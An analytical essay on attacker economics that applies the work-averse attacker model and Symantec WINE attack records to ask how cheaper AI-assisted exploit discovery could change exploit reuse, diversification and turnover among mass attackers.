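# How cheap AI exploit discovery changes attacker economics and exploit reuse

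## How a software flaw becomes a mass attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain something on a real system, such as control of the machine or a copy of its data. Exploit reuse is common among criminals who attack the internet at large. They run the same few working exploits for years and build new ones only when the old ones stop making money. The standard explanation is that a new exploit takes a lot of skilled work before the first attack and very little afterwards, so an attacker who has one that works gains little from building another. AI systems now do part of that early work, so it is uncertain how long exploit reuse will remain common.

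### From flaw to income

Suppose a program that runs on a million web servers contains a flaw. Someone first has to find it, such as an employee of the vendor (the company that makes the program), an independent researcher or a criminal. More and more often, that person directs an AI system to do the search. The finder pays for the search once, however many servers run the program. If the finder tells the vendor, the vendor writes a patch and announces it, and any attacker can then learn of the flaw for free. As a result, many of the flaws used in mass attacks were found by people who never meant to attack anyone.

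Using a known flaw requires a working exploit, so the next stage is to write the first one, called a proof of concept. Researchers and vendors routinely exchange such code while they prepare a patch, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Again, someone has to do this work only once, and it is often a researcher, who may publish the result. The public supply is poorer than it looks, though. The security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that its reviewers most often rejected code repositories because they contained no exploit code.

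A proof of concept only has to work on its author's test machine, but a mass attacker needs an exploit that works nearly every time on strangers' machines, with other versions and settings. Making an exploit that reliable takes expert labour, which is the last part of its fixed cost, meaning everything that someone must spend before the first attack. Few mass attackers do this work themselves. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes them as drawing on a shared pool of attacks, which they can buy on underground markets. Sellers on one Russian market offered exploits singly, in kits or with malware, according to Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017). The specialist who builds the exploit pays the fixed cost once and can recover it from many buyers.

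Delivery is the first stage whose cost depends on the number of targets. To attack servers, the attacker searches the internet for machines that run the program and tries the exploit on each. For attacking personal computers, the classic tool was the exploit kit, a website that checks each visitor's system for vulnerabilities and tries whichever of its exploits fits. The attacker pays for hosting and for a flow of victims, replaces web addresses that defenders have blocked, and keeps disguising the malware so that antivirus software misses it. Allodi and colleagues treat the cost of this upkeep as negligible compared with the cost of a new exploit, partly because attackers can automate the disguising in minutes.

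To make money, the attacker then has to reach a vulnerable machine, the exploit has to work there, and the infected machine has to yield something of value, such as a ransom, stolen passwords, or computing power to rent out. In an invented example, an attacker reaches one in twenty of the million servers and infects one in five of those, gaining control of 10,000 machines. At $3 each, they bring in $30,000, a $10,000 profit on an exploit that cost $20,000 to build. If only 100,000 servers had run the program, the same exploit would have brought in $3,000, a loss of $17,000.

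Defenders' work is similarly split between one-off and repeated tasks. The vendor writes the patch once, but every owner has to test and install it, and many are slow. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that owners may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. Security companies also distribute attack signatures, which are patterns their software uses to recognise attempts to use a particular exploit.

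An exploit earns less as patches and signatures spread, but it may keep bringing in money for a long time. Once owners have patched half the servers in the example, a campaign brings in $15,000. That would no longer justify building the exploit, but the builder has already paid for it, and another campaign costs next to nothing. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) were still picking up attempts on vulnerabilities from 2017, 2018 and 2019 in the first week of September 2026. These attempts show only that attackers still try the old exploits, which may earn them very little.

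The patch also distinguishes zero-days from n-days. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet, so every system that runs the software is open to attack. An n-day is publicly known and usually has a patch, which some owners have not installed. Mass attacks mainly use n-days, because the attacker does not have to discover the flaw. Zero-days occasionally reach mass scale too. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) cites a search of worldwide attack records that found fewer than twenty zero-days. Two of them accounted for two million attacks combined, and the rest for very few.

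### Identifiers, scores and lists

Nearly all the evidence on exploit reuse comes from catalogues that count different things. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. Vendors, open-source projects and research groups assign these identifiers under a programme that CISA sponsors. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 17,223 new CVEs for November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026), and a VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search code. Part of the longer-run growth occurred because more organisations are now allowed to issue identifiers.

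The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. It does not measure how likely an attack is, and it predicts that poorly. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) found that one in five of the vulnerabilities with recorded attacks scored below 6, while more than 6,000 that scored 9 or higher had no recorded attack. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to patch by real-world risk instead of CVSS severity (Mascellino, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, 2026).

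Defenders can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to estimate the chance that attackers will use a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. Two lists of "known exploited vulnerabilities" (KEVs) cover those that attackers have already used, and the lists differ a good deal.

CISA adds a vulnerability to its KEV list only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Failed attempts and attempts on honeypots count as attacks, but scanning for vulnerable systems and publishing a proof of concept do not. The list held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), and 1,814 by early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. VulnCheck's KEV list had more than 3,600 entries in May 2025, 173% more than CISA's at the time, as Bain (2025) wrote in *VulnCheck KEV Surges to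 Track More than 3,600 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly listed vulnerabilities, of which CISA had added only 12 to its list, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

An entry on either list means that somebody attacked the vulnerability. The entry alone does not show whether that was a single intruder or a mass campaign, and the difference matters a great deal for exploit reuse.

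### Mass attackers and attackers who choose their targets

A mass attacker goes after many systems of modest value and does not much care which. Other attackers, including intelligence services and some well-organised criminal groups, pick a few valuable victims and work on each until they get in. Allodi and Etalle distinguish the two by what makes them change methods. A mass attacker needs a new exploit when the old one's success rate across all possible victims falls too low to be profitable. A single company's patch does not matter to a mass attacker, but it can make a good exploit worthless to someone targeting that company.

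In a mass attack, the big expense also comes before the first victim, and each later victim adds almost nothing to the cost. A targeted attack takes much more work for each victim. Allodi and Etalle give the example of the attack on Ukraine's power grid. The first intrusion got the attackers only into the power companies' office networks. They then spent many months exploring and mapping those networks to find a way into the systems that controlled the grid. Little of that work would transfer to another victim.

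The finding that attackers reuse exploits is about mass attackers, and may not hold for spies or even for all criminals. Allodi and colleagues point to thieves who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards, which requires physical access to the equipment. These thieves also have only a small set of exploits, but they update that set rapidly.

### A hundred out of fifty thousand

Allodi and colleagues start by observing that, of the roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities then in public databases, about 100 accounted for the actual risk of attacks on the web. Attackers left nearly all of the 50,000 alone, even though many were severe. This would be very surprising if attackers used whatever flaw was available.

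The 100 probably refers to the small group of vulnerabilities that accounted for most of the attack traffic, not to every vulnerability ever attacked. Allodi and Massacci had counted the attacked vulnerabilities in 2013. Their catalogue held 49,599 vulnerabilities, of which 8,122 had public proof-of-concept code. The security company Symantec had seen attacks on 1,277, equal to about 2.6% of the catalogue's size. Symantec's public data recorded only whether a vulnerability had been attacked, not how often, and left out intruders who targeted specific companies by hand.

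Exploit kits sold by criminals show the same pattern. Allodi and Massacci found exploits for just 114 different vulnerabilities across more than 90 kits. Allodi and Etalle report that a kit held at most five to ten exploits, and three or four in later years. Even with three exploits each, 90 kits would hold 270, so the kits must often have targeted the same vulnerabilities. Newer kits on the Russian market contained fewer exploits than those of 2011, which fits earlier evidence that kit makers were settling on a small number of reliable ones.

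Inclusion in a kit was also by far the best sign that a vulnerability had been attacked. Symantec had recorded attacks on about 76% of the vulnerabilities in kits, compared with 4% of those that had public proof-of-concept code but were not in a kit, and 2% of those with neither. All of these flaws were already public, so discovery cannot explain why attacks were so much more common when criminals had packaged and sold an exploit than when one merely existed.

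More recent counts look similar. Attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Most exploited vulnerabilities are never used in a mass attack. *Vulnerability Abundance* cites a finding by the security firm Kenna that only 6% of exploited vulnerabilities affected more than 1% of organisations.

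### What cheaper exploits could change

If a high fixed cost is what keeps mass attackers on a few old exploits, what happens when AI lowers it?

Cheap AI exploit discovery may change mass attacks very little. Finding the flaw is only part of the fixed cost, and the rest may stay high. Old exploits may also be so profitable that even a cheap new one adds little. Mass attackers would then keep reusing a small core of exploits while the number of known vulnerabilities continued to grow.

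Attackers could instead diversify by using more exploits at once, against more kinds of software. An exploit for the program on 100,000 servers earns $3,000, so it was a bad investment at $20,000 but is profitable at $2,000. At that lower cost, software that was safe because few people used it loses that protection.

Or attackers could replace exploits faster. They would use no more at any one time than they do now, but would drop each one, and the group of targets it reaches, sooner.

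Diversification and faster turnover can produce the same increase in the number of newly attacked vulnerabilities. An attacker who runs four exploits and keeps each for two years needs two new ones a year. That rises to six if the attacker runs twelve exploits for two years each, or still runs four but drops each after eight months. The difference matters to a server owner who patches nine months after the attacks begin, because the patch still prevents more than a year of attacks if attackers have diversified, but comes after the attacks have ended if they have sped up turnover.

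## Why attackers keep using old exploits

Allodi and colleagues model a work-averse attacker, who builds a new exploit only when the expected gain justifies its fixed cost. Many models of computer security instead assume what they call an all-powerful attacker, who will sooner or later exploit any vulnerability they can. They trace this assumption to a 1983 paper by Dolev and Yao, who wanted systems to withstand "arbitrary behavior of the saboteur", and note that later versions changed the attacker's power and speed but never the willingness to attack. The assumption doesn't explain why attackers leave 49,900 of 50,000 vulnerabilities alone.

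### The economics of inaction

The model's logic comes from *The Economics of Inaction* (Stokey, 2008), a textbook on decisions in which any action has a fixed cost, such as changing prices, hiring, and buying durable goods. People facing such a cost usually do nothing, and when they do act, they make a large change. A shop that must reprint its whole catalogue to change one price will tolerate slightly wrong prices for months, then change many at once.

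A fixed cost explains why people act rarely, but it doesn't by itself make waiting worthwhile. *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty* (Bertola, 2009) shows this with a wild mushroom that someone passes on the way to work, where the fixed cost is the detour needed to pick it. The walker could pick the mushroom as soon as it is worth more than the detour, but if it is still growing, it will be worth even more later. If it grows at 2% and the walker discounts the future at 5%, the best time to pick it is when it is worth about 1.67 times the detour. If it has stopped growing, waiting can't make it worth the detour, so the walker gains nothing by delaying.

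So for attackers to gain by waiting, something about the new exploit's value has to change while they wait.

### What goes into the model

Allodi and colleagues model a group of attackers with the same aim, such as infecting Windows computers in the United States. The attackers draw on a shared pool of exploits, so the researchers treat them as one attacker who decides for the whole group. This attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that only average profit matters to them.

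| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of systems in the target population | Not needed separately |
| θ | Share of them that the current exploits reach at the start | Not needed |
| Δθ | Extra share that only the new exploit reaches | N·Δθ is the number to find |
| λ | Rate at which patches and signatures close systems to attack | 4.6 a year |
| δ | Rate at which the attacker discounts future income | 0.2 a year |
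| r | Average yearly revenue per open system | $10 |
| C | Fixed cost of the new exploit | $50,000 or $25 |

The current exploits can reach N·θ systems at first. As patches and attack signatures spread, the number still open after t years falls to

N·θ·e^(−λt)

This formula assumes that the same fraction of the remaining vulnerable systems is patched in every period. If 90% are patched in the first six months, 90% of the rest are patched in the next six, which leaves one in a hundred after a year. λ is then about 4.6 per year. This is roughly the pace in the patching evidence mentioned earlier, from *Mind Your Own Business*, a study of enterprises by Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues.

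Some owners patch very late or never, so an old exploit can keep a few targets for much longer than the formula's constant rate implies. At that rate, no system would still be vulnerable to a 2017 flaw by 2026, even if a billion had been at the start.

The revenue r is an average over every open system, including those the attacker never reaches or fails to infect. Allodi and colleagues mention that the reward could be reputation on hacker forums instead of money, but r and C must be in the same unit to be compared. The discount rate δ makes a dollar next year worth less than a dollar today. Attackers have reason to discount heavily because they can't know which flaws people will discover or how reliably the exploits will work.

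The last factor is the cost of upkeep, which Allodi and colleagues assume is negligible next to C. An attacker should retire an exploit when running it costs more than it brings in, which almost never happens when upkeep is so low. Suppose an exploit starts with 100,000 vulnerable systems, each bringing in $10 a year. If only ten are left after two years, they still bring in $100 a year, so an attacker who spends less than that on upkeep will keep using the exploit.

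Attackers add few new exploits because of the fixed cost, C, and keep using old ones because upkeep is low. If AI lowers only C, attackers have more reason to add exploits but no new reason to drop the ones they have.

### A simple test for the next exploit

In the full model, the attacker chooses a series of dates for adding exploits to maximize total discounted profit. Allodi and colleagues consider only the next exploit, arguing that later ones are discounted so heavily that they barely affect the present choice. With a single update, their equations can be reworked into the short rule below, which they do not state themselves.

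Let T be the date on which the attacker adds the new exploit. Until then, the old exploit earns

r·N·θ/(λ+δ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+δ)T))

and after T it earns

r·N·θ/(λ+δ) · e^(−(λ+δ)T)

Together these come to r·N·θ/(λ+δ), whatever T is. The old exploit's income is the same whether the attacker adds the new one tomorrow, in ten years or never, so it has no bearing on the decision. The only part of the profit that depends on T is the new exploit's income less its cost, discounted back to today:

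e^(−δT) · [r·N·Δθ/(λ+δ) − C]

If the amount in square brackets is positive, delay only shrinks a gain, and the attacker should build the exploit at once. If it is negative, building loses money on any date, and the attacker should never do it. The attacker should therefore add the exploit if

r·N·Δθ/(λ+δ) > C

Each additional system an attacker can reach brings in r a year until a patch or signature cuts off access. The total value today of reaching that system is r/(λ+δ), where λ is the yearly rate at which access is cut off and δ is the yearly rate at which the attacker discounts later income.

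In Allodi and colleagues' equations, the old and new exploits earn money from different machines, so a new exploit doesn't reduce what the old one earns. An attacker with a very profitable exploit therefore has as much reason to build another as someone whose exploit has stopped working. Both hold back because most flaws would add too few systems to cover C. This rule differs from the usual explanation of reuse, which Allodi and colleagues give in their text, that the best strategy is to deploy a new exploit only when the old ones no longer provide a suitable profit.

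In the model, an attacker also has no reason to wait before building a new exploit, because all of its targets are unpatched on the day it launches, however late that is. The attacker should therefore either build it now or not build it at all.

Waiting is worse with an n-day, because owners start installing the patch when the vendor releases it, whether or not an attacker has written an exploit. If owners patch 90% of systems within six months, an attacker who waits that long has only a tenth of the targets left. A flaw that was barely worth exploiting on the day of the patch would still be worth exploiting six months later only if it had originally affected ten times as many systems.

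### How many systems are enough

With the values in the table, each newly reachable system is worth $10 divided by 4.8, or about $2.08. An exploit that costs $50,000 must reach about 24,000 new systems to break even, and one that costs $25 must reach about 12. Software with a few hundred users is therefore a profitable target if the exploit costs $25, but far too small a target if it costs $50,000.

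The $10 figure is invented and probably generous. In the earlier example of a flaw on a million web servers, a campaign earned $30,000, or three cents per vulnerable server. An attacker who ran one such campaign a year would need about 8 million new systems to justify the $50,000 exploit and about 4,000 to justify the $25 one. The ratio between the two stays the same because the required number of systems is proportional to C.

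Patching speed matters nearly as much as cost. Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks* compares how long enterprises with more than 1,000 machines took to patch 90% of them against flaws in client software. The fastest took less than 10 days and the slowest took 500. The $50,000 exploit would need about 421,000 new systems if every owner patched in 10 days, but only about 9,400 if every owner took 500. The slowest enterprise was in capital markets and the fastest was in hotels, restaurants and leisure, so an attacker couldn't reliably guess a company's patching speed from its industry.

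The discount rate hardly matters, because patching destroys most of an exploit's value long before discounting does. Raising δ from 0.2 to 1, a rate that implies an extremely impatient attacker, moves the threshold only from 24,000 to 28,000 systems.

### The published waiting time

Allodi and colleagues do not state the simple test. They give a formula for the date on which the attacker renews the exploit:

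T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − (δ/(λ+δ))·Δθ·N]

The first term in the brackets, C/r, is the number of years one system would take to earn back the fixed cost. At a cost of $50,000 and revenue of $10 a year, that is 5,000 years. The second term is the number of newly reachable systems, scaled down for patching and discounting. It shortens the wait because more new targets make the exploit more attractive. Higher revenue per system also shortens the wait, while a higher cost lengthens it. Because of the logarithm, even a large change in cost has a modest effect on the date. The factor 1/δ converts the result into time.

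This formula can give a finite wait, even though the same equations reduce to now or never, because the proposition adds a condition that the attacker keeps waiting only while the marginal profit from waiting is at least the revenue from one machine. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, an earlier working paper that contains the proof, explain that real attackers think in whole machines, so once further delay would gain less than one machine's revenue, the attacker treats the gain as zero and builds the exploit.

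The extra condition applies only to exploits that fail the simple test. For example, if an exploit costs $50,000 and reaches 10,000 new systems worth about $20,800 in total, building it loses about $29,200. Postponing that loss is worth about $5,800 a year at first and less as time passes. After about 32 years, the benefit of waiting falls to $10 a year, the revenue from one machine. Under the extra condition, the attacker then builds the exploit even though it still loses money, which someone who cared only about profit would never do.

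The formula as published gives 42 years for this case, not 32, because its units do not match. C/r is a number of systems multiplied by years, while the term subtracted from it is a number of systems. The mismatch comes from the proof in the working paper, where a factor of δ attached to C disappears between two lines. Restoring it changes the first term to δ·C/r:

T* = (1/δ) · ln[δ·C/r − (δ/(λ+δ))·Δθ·N]

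The missing factor also affects the working paper's rule for when an attacker should postpone an exploit indefinitely. With δ at 0.2, the rule's cost limit is a fifth of what it should be. An exploit that cost $20,000 and reached 24,000 new systems would earn about $50,000, but under the printed rule the attacker should postpone it indefinitely.

Allodi and colleagues also use the formula to predict the shortest time attackers will wait. They take discount rates between 1% and 20% from the economics literature and conclude that this minimum is between 100 and 400 days. But 1/δ equals 100 days only if the discount rate is 1% a day. If the rates are annual, 1/δ ranges from about 5.5 years to 100 years.

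The formula is therefore not much use for predicting dates, but it ranks exploits sensibly, and the simple test gives the same ranking. Under both, attackers should prefer exploits that are cheap to build, reach many new systems and earn more from each. Allodi and colleagues use the model to predict that mass attackers will favour flaws that are easy to exploit, use one exploit per software version and adopt new ones slowly. They tested these predictions on two million attack records. The first two also follow from the simple test, which implies that new exploits will be rare but not that there will be a delay before each one.

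### A second exploit for the same software

Suppose an attacker has a working exploit for version 7 of a program and learns of another flaw in version 7. Every system with the second flaw also has the first, so a new exploit would reach no additional systems (Δθ = 0). It would earn nothing extra, so it isn't worth building whether it costs $50,000 or $25.

That is why Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one reliable exploit per software version. If so, they conclude, defenders who can't update their systems, such as operators of industrial control systems, may be able to stop most mass attacks on a given version with a filter that blocks that exploit.

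But a filter also gives the attacker a reason to build the second exploit. Suppose 100,000 systems run version 7. Six months after the attacks begin, half of them have an update that fixes both flaws. In both the updated and the non-updated half, 80% of systems have a filter signature that blocks the first exploit. The first exploit therefore works on only 10,000 systems, which matches the 90% decline in the main example. Another 40,000 have the signature but not the update. If the signature doesn't recognise the second exploit, that exploit works on those 40,000 too. At $2.08 each, they are worth about $83,000, enough to justify a $50,000 exploit.

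The model leaves out this gain. Allodi and colleagues start their working paper with separate rates for patches and signatures, but then merge them into a single rate, λ. As a result, the model treats any system protected against the first exploit as permanently protected against a second one, even if the owner has only installed a filter.

An attacker can also gain by waiting to replace a blocked exploit. The replacement is worth more when more systems have the signature but lack the update. The number of these systems grows as the signature spreads, then shrinks as owners update. In this example, it peaks at nearly 42,000 after about four and a half months. This is much closer to the usual account, in which attackers use an old exploit until defences make it less effective and then switch.

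The cost of a new exploit made no difference while the first one still worked, but it matters a great deal once defenders block it. At $25, a replacement pays for itself once about a dozen systems have the signature but not the update. The attacker could then replace exploits as often as defenders blocked them, as long as version 7 had other usable flaws. The attacker would exploit more vulnerabilities, but owners of other software would be no more exposed than before.

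Attackers can regain far fewer systems when updates fix every known flaw at once. If all the owners in the example had closed the first flaw by installing such an update, and none had relied on a signature, the attacker would regain no systems with the second exploit.

### When building costs almost nothing

Allodi and colleagues treat the all-powerful attacker as the special case of their model where C/r falls to zero. They conclude that this attacker could deploy a new exploit, even a low-impact one, at any time. Under the simple test, however, the attacker should immediately use a free exploit that reaches any new systems, because delay only postpones the income. The timing is arbitrary only if the exploit reaches no new systems.

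They found one real pair of exploits close to this limit. Both targeted Internet Explorer 7, and the code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the other's, so the second took almost no work to make. Neither was very reliable, so the second may have added a few targets by working on machines where the first had failed.

As C falls, though, upkeep stops being negligible. Suppose an attacker spends $500 a year on each exploit to keep it working and deliver it to victims. That is 1% of the cost of a $50,000 exploit, but twenty times the cost of a $25 one. At $10 per system, the exploit needs 50 open systems to cover its upkeep, so the threshold of 12 no longer applies. Even a cheaper exploit would need that many. Upkeep would also give the attacker a reason to drop old exploits, since each would become unprofitable once fewer than 50 systems remained open. The original model includes no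 such reason.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of negligible upkeep could also fail if defenders widely adopted a technique that recognised every variant of an attack. Disguising malware would then no longer be cheap, and the model would need at least partial revision.

Even if exploits cost only $25 each, an attacker who wanted to make money would still choose among them. At that price, exploits for all the new CVEs that Epoch AI lists for November 2026 would cost about $430,000, and many would target software that the attacker could already break into or that almost nobody runs. How close real costs have come to $25 is an empirical question.

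### Scarce skills and slow suppliers

Work aversion may not be the only reason so few exploits are in use. Perhaps only a handful of people can write working exploits, and they are willing to write more but already working at full capacity. Allodi and colleagues doubt this explanation, because several sellers compete on underground markets and the exploits sold there stay in use for a long time. They concede that checking it would mean identifying all the exploit developers and watching them work, which is hard or impossible.

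AI's effect depends on why attackers don't build more new exploits. If new exploits aren't worth their cost, lower costs will lead attackers to build the ones that become worthwhile. If attackers lack skilled people, AI will help only to the extent that it does those people's work. An AI system that found flaws but left a specialist to make every exploit reliable might then add very few new exploits.

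Allodi and colleagues also suggest that attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the components of an attack, or to establish working relationships with them. Rental services for delivering attacks show that a supply chain exists, but not that it works well. Attackers who had trouble buying components would also ration their exploits and adopt new ones slowly, so their behaviour could look like work aversion. In that case, cheaper discovery would do little for them unless AI also let them manage without the suppliers.

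## What two million attack records show

Allodi and colleagues tested their model on attacks that reached victims, because researchers can't watch criminals decide whether to build an exploit. Their records, which they extracted in July 2013, came from the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE), a sample of the detections that Symantec's security software reported from customers who had agreed to share them. WINE covered more than a million machines, with up to three years of attacks on each.

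### Pairs of attacks

Symantec's software logged the signature of each attack it recognised. Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's threat descriptions to link each signature to a CVE, then looked up the affected software and its last vulnerable version in the US National Vulnerability Database. They started with 1,573 signatures and dropped 112 that could match attacks on more than one vulnerability.

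They then paired attacks on the same machine and counted the days between them. Each row of the final dataset groups machines with the same history. For example, one row covers 186 machines in Italy that received an attack on a vulnerability from 2003 and, 83 days later, an attack on a vulnerability from 2008. The dataset has 2,324,500 rows, so the "two million attack signatures" in the article's title are groups of paired attacks.

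The model predicts how common different pairs of attacks should be. Attacking the same vulnerability twice requires no new exploit, so these pairs should be the most common. Moving to a different vulnerability in another version of the same program requires a new exploit but reaches new machines, so it should happen less often. Moving to a different vulnerability in the same version also requires a new exploit but reaches no new machines, so it should almost never happen.

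*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier analysis of WINE, gives the clearest breakdown by type of software. It covers attacks from July 2009 to July 2012 on 120 vulnerabilities in 48 programs. It excludes flaws in Windows itself because upgrading Windows could give a machine a new identifier, which would break its attack history.

| Software | Most common pair | Next most common | Median days to an attack on a different vulnerability |
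|---|---|---|---|
| Browser plugins | Same vulnerability | New version | 454 |
| Internet Explorer | Same vulnerability | New version, after removal of one unusual pair | 214 |
| Server software | Same vulnerability | No clear difference | 117 |
| Productivity software | Same vulnerability | No other pairs | No data |

The study's strongest result is that, in every type of software, repeat attacks on the same vulnerability were much more common than attacks on a different one. The evidence for one exploit per version is less consistent. Plugins fit the prediction, and so does Internet Explorer once the unusual pair is excluded. The data on productivity software can't test it, because no machine received an attack on a second vulnerability. For servers, attacks on a different vulnerability were sometimes more common in the same version than in another version, but the difference was small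 enough to be chance.

### How long old exploits last

When a machine was attacked twice within about 800 days, the second attack was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a different one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same vulnerability. If attackers had picked evenly at random from the 120 vulnerabilities in the 2015 analysis, they would have repeated one less than 1% of the time.

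The medians in the table range from 117 to 454 days, so attackers started using new exploits long before they stopped using the old ones. The model predicts this overlap when upkeep is cheap. The 800 days therefore don't measure how long attackers waited before using a new exploit or how often they built one.

The medians are close to the minimum wait of 100 to 400 days that Allodi and colleagues predicted, but this match is poor evidence for the model. They based that range on discount rates of 1% to 20%, and if those rates are annual, the same calculation gives waits of more than five years.

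Allodi and Massacci attribute the differences between types of software to how quickly owners patch. They argue that when owners update quickly, old exploits stop working sooner, so attackers need new ones sooner. They had no data on update speed for each type and assumed that servers were updated faster than consumer software. Even if that is right, the later model implies that fast patching has the opposite effect, because it makes a new exploit less worth building.

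Firewalls and intrusion detection systems may explain the server results better. Companies often put servers behind them, and both papers suggest that attackers may need several exploits for one version to get past these defenses. The model leaves out the gain from replacing a blocked exploit. That gain would explain both the short wait and the extra exploits per version.

### What the regression adds

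Allodi and colleagues also ran regressions to estimate how the number of machines in each row of the data varied with the delay between the two attacks and the features of the second vulnerability. The estimates below come from the fullest standard regression, which controls for country, how often attackers hit the machine, and whether its owner had moved or upgraded it.

| Feature | Coefficient | Machines in the row |
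|---|---|---|
| One more year between attacks | −0.091 | 9% fewer |
| Second vulnerability is easy to exploit | −0.464 | 37% fewer |
| Second vulnerability has high impact | +0.236 | 27% more |
| Second vulnerability has higher impact than the first | −0.209 | 19% fewer |

All four coefficients have the signs the model predicts. The negative coefficient for easy exploits matters most for AI. Attackers can recover the cost of a cheap exploit from fewer machines, so they can profit from using it on smaller groups of targets. If that explains the negative coefficient, attackers were already doing this on a small scale, and cheaper AI exploits would encourage more of it.

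The regression only weakly supports that reading, though. It measures ease of exploitation by a coarse CVSS rating, and nobody knows what the exploits cost. It also includes only vulnerabilities that attackers used, so it can't show which ones they passed over, which makes it a poor test of the prediction that attackers prefer easy flaws.

The full regression explains about 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), and most of that comes from the controls. Without them, the delay and the vulnerability's features explain only 1.7%. The standard errors are tiny, but with more than two million rows almost any difference would be statistically significant.

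Two of the signs also change between versions of the regression. The effect of delay is positive when delay is the only variable, which Allodi and colleagues mention as the only exception to their predictions. They don't mention the second sign change, which appears in a version that has no controls and gives less weight to outliers. In that version, a higher impact than the first vulnerability's goes with slightly more machines (+0.012) instead of fewer.

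The effect of delay is also surprisingly small. In the equation behind the regression, the coefficient on delay is minus λ, the model's patching rate, so the estimated rate is about 0.09 a year, compared with 4.6 in the earlier worked example. At the lower rate, the number of open systems would take more than seven years to halve.

The gap probably exists because WINE records attempts whether or not they could have worked. An attacker can keep sending an exploit to machines whose owners patched them years ago. Attempts would then decline much more slowly than the attacker's income, and old exploits would look more useful than they are.

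### The Internet Explorer exception

In the Internet Explorer data, attacks on a second vulnerability in the same version initially outnumbered attacks on a new version. One pair of vulnerabilities caused the whole reversal. Both were the same kind of flaw in Internet Explorer 7, and they became public 98 days apart. This is the pair mentioned earlier, in which one exploit was almost a copy of the other. Allodi and colleagues found the similarity by comparing the code on Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits.

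Allodi and colleagues count the pair as support for the model, because a second exploit appeared when its cost was close to zero. But low cost alone doesn't explain why the second exploit appeared, since even a free exploit is only worth using if it adds targets.

The other part of the explanation is that both exploits often failed, so having both gave an attacker a second chance at each machine. Suppose each works on 40% of vulnerable machines and their failures are unrelated. Together they work on 64%, and a third exploit like them would raise that to 78%. Allodi and Massacci point out that the attacker gets the combined success of two exploits for the price of one.

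This suggests that attackers using AI might avoid one remaining cost, that of paying an expert to make an exploit reliable. Several cheap, unreliable exploits for the same version might be enough, but only if they failed on different machines. If the same security setting stopped all of them, the extra ones would add nothing.

This is the study's only case of exploit building at near-zero cost, and the researchers explained it after seeing the result. The sequence of events is also unclear. The attack on the 2010 vulnerability came before the attack on the 2009 one, and the two papers disagree about which exploit was the copy. But the records do show that attackers used both, which is enough to show that they will break their habit of using one exploit per version.

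### Other explanations for the same records

A shortage of skilled developers could produce similar records. People with little time to write exploits would also choose easy flaws in popular software and avoid covering the same version twice. The Internet Explorer pair fits this explanation too, because copying saves time as well as money. The records also fit the earlier explanation that attackers have trouble finding suppliers.

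Groups that run targeted campaigns rely on known vulnerabilities, as mass attackers do. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) found that most of the groups it studied preferred vulnerabilities that were already public. Some of these groups have far more money and skill than an ordinary criminal, so the preference alone doesn't show that high costs are holding attackers back.

Underground markets provide some evidence against a shortage of developers. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* studied a Russian market where sellers' packages contained 89 exploits for only 57 vulnerabilities, all in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle products. Developers who were short of time would have little reason to write another exploit for the same flaw, although some of the 89 may be the same code in different packages. The paper also suggests that kit makers picked the most reliable exploits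 from those that others sold individually. If so, they had more exploits available than they wanted, which fits work aversion better than a shortage of developers.

If AI helps attackers, where new exploits appear and which attackers speed up could indicate which explanation is right. If exploit developers are scarce, popular software probably has profitable flaws that nobody has had time to exploit, so new exploits should appear there first. If cost is the obstacle, attackers are probably already using the profitable flaws in popular software, so new exploits should target programs with fewer users. If reliance on suppliers is the obstacle, attackers who do everything themselves should speed up, while those who buy their tools should change little until AI can replace the sellers.

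Some of the repetition may come from malware that spreads by itself, which keeps attacking new machines with its original exploit even after its author has lost interest. WINE doesn't identify the attacker, so it can't be used to separate these attacks from deliberate reuse.

### Old records from desktop computers

Symantec could log only attacks for which it had a signature, so a new exploit that matched no existing signature went unrecorded until analysts wrote one. This makes old exploits look more common than they were. The records also depend on users' behavior, since someone who opens email attachments but avoids dubious websites will receive only some attacks. Allodi and colleagues also warn that data on affected software versions are sometimes wrong, which matters a good deal for a claim about exploits per version. They call for replications with other security companies' data.

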